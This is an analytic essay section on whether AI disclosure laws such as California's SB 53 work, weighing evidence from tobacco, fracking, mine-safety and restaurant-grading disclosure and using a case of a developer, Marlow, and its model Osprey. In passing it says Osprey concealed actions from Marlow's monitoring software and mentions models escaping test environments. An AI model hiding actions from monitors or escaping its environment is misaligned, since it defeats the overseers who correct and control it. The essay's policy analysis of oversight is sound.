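The California Report of June 2025 bases much of its case for disclosure on the first premise. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier laboratories "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", and give two examples of industries that withheld such information. Tobacco companies paid for public statements in 1954 that stressed uncertainty about smoking, while their private research confirmed the danger. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

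Bommasani and colleagues don't suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. The case for disclosure is stronger for AI in one respect. Outside scientists could study smokers, and had found the link with lung cancer by the 1950s, whereas nobody outside Marlow could study Osprey during its months of internal use.

However, developers may not know very much. The California Report concedes that they are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology" on their own, and that disclosure can't reveal what they have not found. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Developers may also know little about how people use a model once others can download and run it. The companies that host such models can often count users better than the developers can.

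The premise holds well for test results, safeguards and events inside the company. It is much weaker for effects on society, which many developers don't test for. A duty to publish only what a company already knows can even reward it for not finding out more. The remedy is to require testing as well as reporting, as the EU Code does for its four compulsory risks.

### Whether a duty brings it out

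A company that must publish can still choose what to emphasise. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 transparency policies, covering subjects from company accounts to food labels, and concluded that a policy has to keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes. AI developers already report more fully on capabilities than on risks, and announce stronger promises more clearly than weaker ones.

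Publishing risk findings can also add to a developer's legal costs. If Marlow publishes Osprey's worrying May score, a lawyer for anyone the model later harms will quote it. Bommasani and colleagues reply that openness should reduce lawsuits overall, because a company with good, verified practices is easier to defend. Secrecy did not protect the tobacco companies from lawsuits, and their 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion in its first 25 years.

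That should reassure a careful developer. But a developer with poor practices becomes more exposed when it publishes them, and the public most needs information from such developers. Fear of a bad ranking, which companies raised over the Hiroshima reports, also discourages them from publishing. A legal duty helps only if omitting a bad result is riskier for the developer than including it, which requires both a penalty and a good chance that someone will find the omission. SB 53 has a penalty but sets no minimum level of detail for its risk summaries, so a vague summary is often the safest choice for the developer.

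In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen argues that experts who have to justify themselves in public may invent reasons that sound acceptable. Nguyen thinks the effect on honest experts can be worse, because they may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow and so stop using much of their expertise. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below its threshold for new biological weapons largely because of what experts noticed while working with it. A company that expected hostile readers might rely on a test score instead, since a number is easier to defend. Relying on the score would have meant more caution with Mythos 5.1, but it could give false reassurance about another model.

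Filing the full reasoning with a specialist regulator reduces this pressure, because its staff can follow a technical judgement. The public would still get the simplified version.

### Who reads the reports

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* describes ten limits of transparency as an ideal. It disputes the common assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. This objection is strong for AI models, because someone with a complete copy of Osprey could inspect every number in it and still not know why it concealed actions from Marlow's monitoring software.

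A risk report can be useful without explaining how a model works internally, though. A reader who knows that Osprey's May score was above Marlow's threshold can question the release without knowing how the model produced that score. But the reader can't tell from the score how Osprey will behave in untested conditions.

Many readers will struggle even with a well-written report. American employers have had to provide safety sheets on hazardous chemicals since the 1980s, and one study cited by Fung and colleagues found that workers understood only about 60% of the information. Fung and colleagues argue that people use new information when it helps them reach a goal they already have, arrives when and where they make the decision, and is easy to understand.

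A bank choosing a customer-service model would probably use a clear figure on leaks of personal data if it appeared in the purchasing documents. It has much less reason to read forty pages on biological weapons, because choosing a different supplier would not protect the bank from an epidemic. Diners can avoid a dirty restaurant, but as Bommasani and colleagues point out, individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society. Customer pressure is therefore more likely to reduce privacy risks and unequal performance than catastrophic risk.

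For catastrophic risk, the useful readers are regulators, researchers, watchdogs and journalists. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience". This audience can be small. Few people read banks' mortgage statistics, but American advocacy groups used them to expose discrimination, and regulators used them when deciding whether to approve bank mergers. Fung and colleagues rate mortgage disclosure among the most effective policies they studied. AI reporting has a small critical audience, including the Midas Project, but no regulator in California has to consult a risk report before a model goes on sale.

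Where information is published can affect safety, even when the information is already public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already available on the federal mine-safety agency's website. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by these companies with other mines before and after the change. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%.

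Investors seem to have been part of the reason. A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average after it filed a notice that inspectors had found an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. But government inspectors wrote the underlying citations, so the mine owners could not soften them. An AI developer that put its own risk ratings in its annual report would give the same investors much less reliable information.

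### Whether developers respond

The most useful response may come before publication. If Marlow knows it must publish the May score, it may strengthen Osprey's safeguards first, and outsiders may never see that the duty had any effect. Bommasani and colleagues also expect competition to help. They argue that once companies' safety measures are public and verified, a company that falls behind will attract scrutiny, which should start a "race to the top".

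Fracking provides the best evidence that disclosure can change an industry whose harm falls on the public. Fracking forces fluid into rock to release oil and gas, and produces large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. From about 2010, many American states made operators disclose where their wells were, who ran them and which chemicals they used. Many observers doubted that this would reduce pollution, since the rules did not limit it.

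*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) tested this with data on 154,324 wells in 16 states and 325,351 measurements of water quality between 2006 and 2019. Because states introduced their disclosure rules at different times, the researchers could compare rivers near fracked wells with nearby rivers that had none, before and after each rule. Concentrations of four salts associated with fracking fell by 9% to 14%, and the fall was statistically significant for all but bromide. Pollution normally peaks three to six months after drilling starts, and those peaks fell by 22%.

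Operators achieved this mostly by handling wastewater better, with fewer spills, and only slightly by drilling fewer wells. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. After the rules took effect, local news coverage increased, more people volunteered for anti-fracking groups, and protests became more common. This fits premises 3 and 4 closely, because people who could apply pressure received the information, and companies changed their practices.

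Unlike a fracking well, a frontier model has no neighbours who can protest at the site or watch a particular river. The fracking researchers could also check operators' behaviour against water samples that the operators did not control, whereas most evidence about how a frontier model behaves inside a company comes from that company.

Later evidence has undermined the best-known success in this field. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998, and a study five years later found that they had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world then adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. It found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades arrived, so admissions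 were already falling from a peak. The original method also showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019), who conducted the original study, defended the fall in hospitalizations when measured against the rest of California, but accepted that it was not statistically significant against the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not retest the original findings that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Restaurants may therefore have become cleaner without any measurable effect on illness. Fung and colleagues had rated the policy highly effective, partly because of the hospital figures.

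The American duty to give notice of factory closures and mass layoffs is a clearer example of unchanged behaviour. Fung and colleagues rated it and one other policy, out of eight, ineffective. By the time a company gives notice, it has already decided to close the factory. It can also avoid the duty by spreading layoffs out so that each round affects fewer than 50 workers. A report published on the day a model is released has a similar timing problem, because the company has already decided to release the model. The report can influence the next release, but it can do little about the current one unless somebody has the power to withdraw the model.

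Companies can also respond to disclosure in ways that make matters worse. Ho and colleagues cite research that concluded that report cards on heart surgery reduced social welfare because hospitals became more selective about their patients. A developer could similarly drop tests that its models tend to fail. Disclosing weak safeguards might also lead rivals to weaken theirs. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor.

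There appears to be no study of AI reporting comparable to the one on fracking, and such a study would be hard to do. When Ho and colleagues designed a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that the trial could easily have missed even a 20% fall. AI catastrophes are far rarer than food poisoning, so researchers would have to count smaller events, such as models escaping from test environments. Those counts would depend on companies noticing and reporting the events.

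### What reporting costs

Developers and their critics disagree about how large the downsides of openness would be, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers could disclose more with little or no downside. Developers already have much of the information. They lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and they can give truly sensitive commercial details to the government if officials keep them secure.

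Trade-secret exemptions reduce the benefits of disclosure as well as its burdens. EPIC's *Disclosure of hydraulic fracturing activities leads to reduced pollution* reports that water quality improved more in states that allowed fewer of these exemptions and required faster disclosure. This supports limiting such exemptions for AI, although the chemicals in a well are easier to list than the methods behind a model.

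Details that could help attackers are a more serious concern. The California Report recommends publishing general information about risks, and telling everyone who can fix a specific flaw about it before making it public. That is standard practice in computer security, where hiding a flaw rarely protects anyone for long. It works less well in biology, because a software company can fix a flaw before the details are published, but there is no quick fix for a new pathogen. A developer's report can still give the test, the score and the threshold while leaving out the model's answers, which only a regulator or a trusted assessor needs to see.

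The burden on small firms depends mainly on where the law sets its thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics thought the bill could be unduly burdensome and inhibit innovation. SB 53 does not require smaller developers like Tarn to publish risk summaries, so the public can learn somewhat less.

Reporting costs a large developer little compared with the possible harm. If it cost $5 million a year, it would cover its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, or of a $1 billion catastrophe by 1 in 200. Nobody knows whether reporting achieves either reduction, and this calculation leaves out any help that reports give attackers.

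Becoming safer also has a cost. In the mining study, labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, probably because safer working takes more time. If disclosure reduces risk in AI, delayed releases and extra safeguards will probably cost companies more than writing the reports. Companies may reasonably count these changes as a burden, but the duty to disclose is meant to bring them about.

### The case for voluntary reporting

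Some supporters of voluntary reporting stress that it can adapt quickly and spread good practice. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI website, calls voluntary approaches "agile and adaptive", in contrast to legally binding reporting. It compares the Hiroshima questionnaire with the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, whose work gradually became a shared reference point. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), Business at OECD welcomes a common format that companies use "at the discretion of individual organizations", and expects it to help identify and spread good practices.

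Neither text rejects legislation. The article describes voluntary governance as one part of a broader set of oversight measures, so these supporters do not claim that it is enough.

Supporters of this position agree that developers have useful knowledge. They consider the legal duty in premise 2 unnecessary because they expect companies to volunteer what they know. Under premise 4, they rely more on companies learning from each other than on outside pressure, and under premise 5 they expect lower costs.

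The Hiroshima questionnaire has been adaptable, since the OECD replaced it within 16 months, whereas California's legislature has to pass a bill to change SB 53's thresholds. But the revision also removed the words "bias" and "discrimination", so flexibility can weaken reporting as well as improve it. The comparison with the internet is also of limited help, because a company that ignores internet standards may find that its products don't connect to anyone else's, while Meta and xAI can ignore the Hiroshima questionnaire and sell their models as before. Voluntary reporting can teach willing companies a good deal, but it fails at premise 2 for the companies with the most to hide.

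### Disclosure as a source of evidence

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". A year later, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues called the law "a critical first step" that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Singer also helped lead the California Report, so the three texts represent one school of thought more than separate opinions. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, who is outside that group, reaches a similar conclusion.

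People who hold this view accept all five premises but interpret the third and fourth differently from someone who expects customers or protesters to put pressure on companies. They think the most important readers are lawmakers and the most important response is a better law, so disclosure can be worthwhile even if no developer changes its behaviour this year.

This is a sensible answer to uncertainty, and there are signs it can work. Illinois built on California's text and added audits, and California has since begun setting standards for independent verification. But the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to ask for a stronger SB 53, and reports under the law have not yet had a comparable effect.

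A weak first disclosure rule can also prevent stronger ones. The California Report describes how this happened with tobacco. In 1966, the first federal rule required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that wording and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill to require a skull and crossbones. The federal rule then overrode more assertive efforts by the states.

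### Disclosure without safety limits

Critics of disclosure-only laws also want limits on what companies may do. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the law "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, no minimum standard for a company's commitments, and no plan for an emergency. If a company found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, the law itself would not require it to reduce that risk.

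Marlow, for instance, could publish Osprey's May score and keep selling the model, as long as its framework did not promise otherwise. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes SB 53 as requiring developers to "manage, assess and mitigate" catastrophic risks, but the act requires them to describe their approach and follow it. A reader of that description may wrongly think that the state has set a safety limit.

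Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that companies hold important information, but doubts that premise 2 holds without verification, or premise 4 without binding standards. It wants a federal agency with the power to set standards, update rules and respond to emergencies. Some scholars go further and warn of "transparency washing", in which publication takes the place of real change. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public reports give journalists, researchers and civil society information they can act on, especially if the government has planned how it will use the reports.

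The strongest claim, that requiring disclosure without setting limits mainly protects the companies, has some historical support. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, only after technology companies had fiercely opposed SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have made developers liable for serious harm. But OpenAI opposed SB 53 too, which would be odd if the law mainly protected developers, and California has sued the company over assurances it gave voluntarily. The claim would apply much better to a federal law that required only disclosure and overrode stricter state rules. Companies would then avoid the audits in Illinois in return for publishing documents that many already publish.
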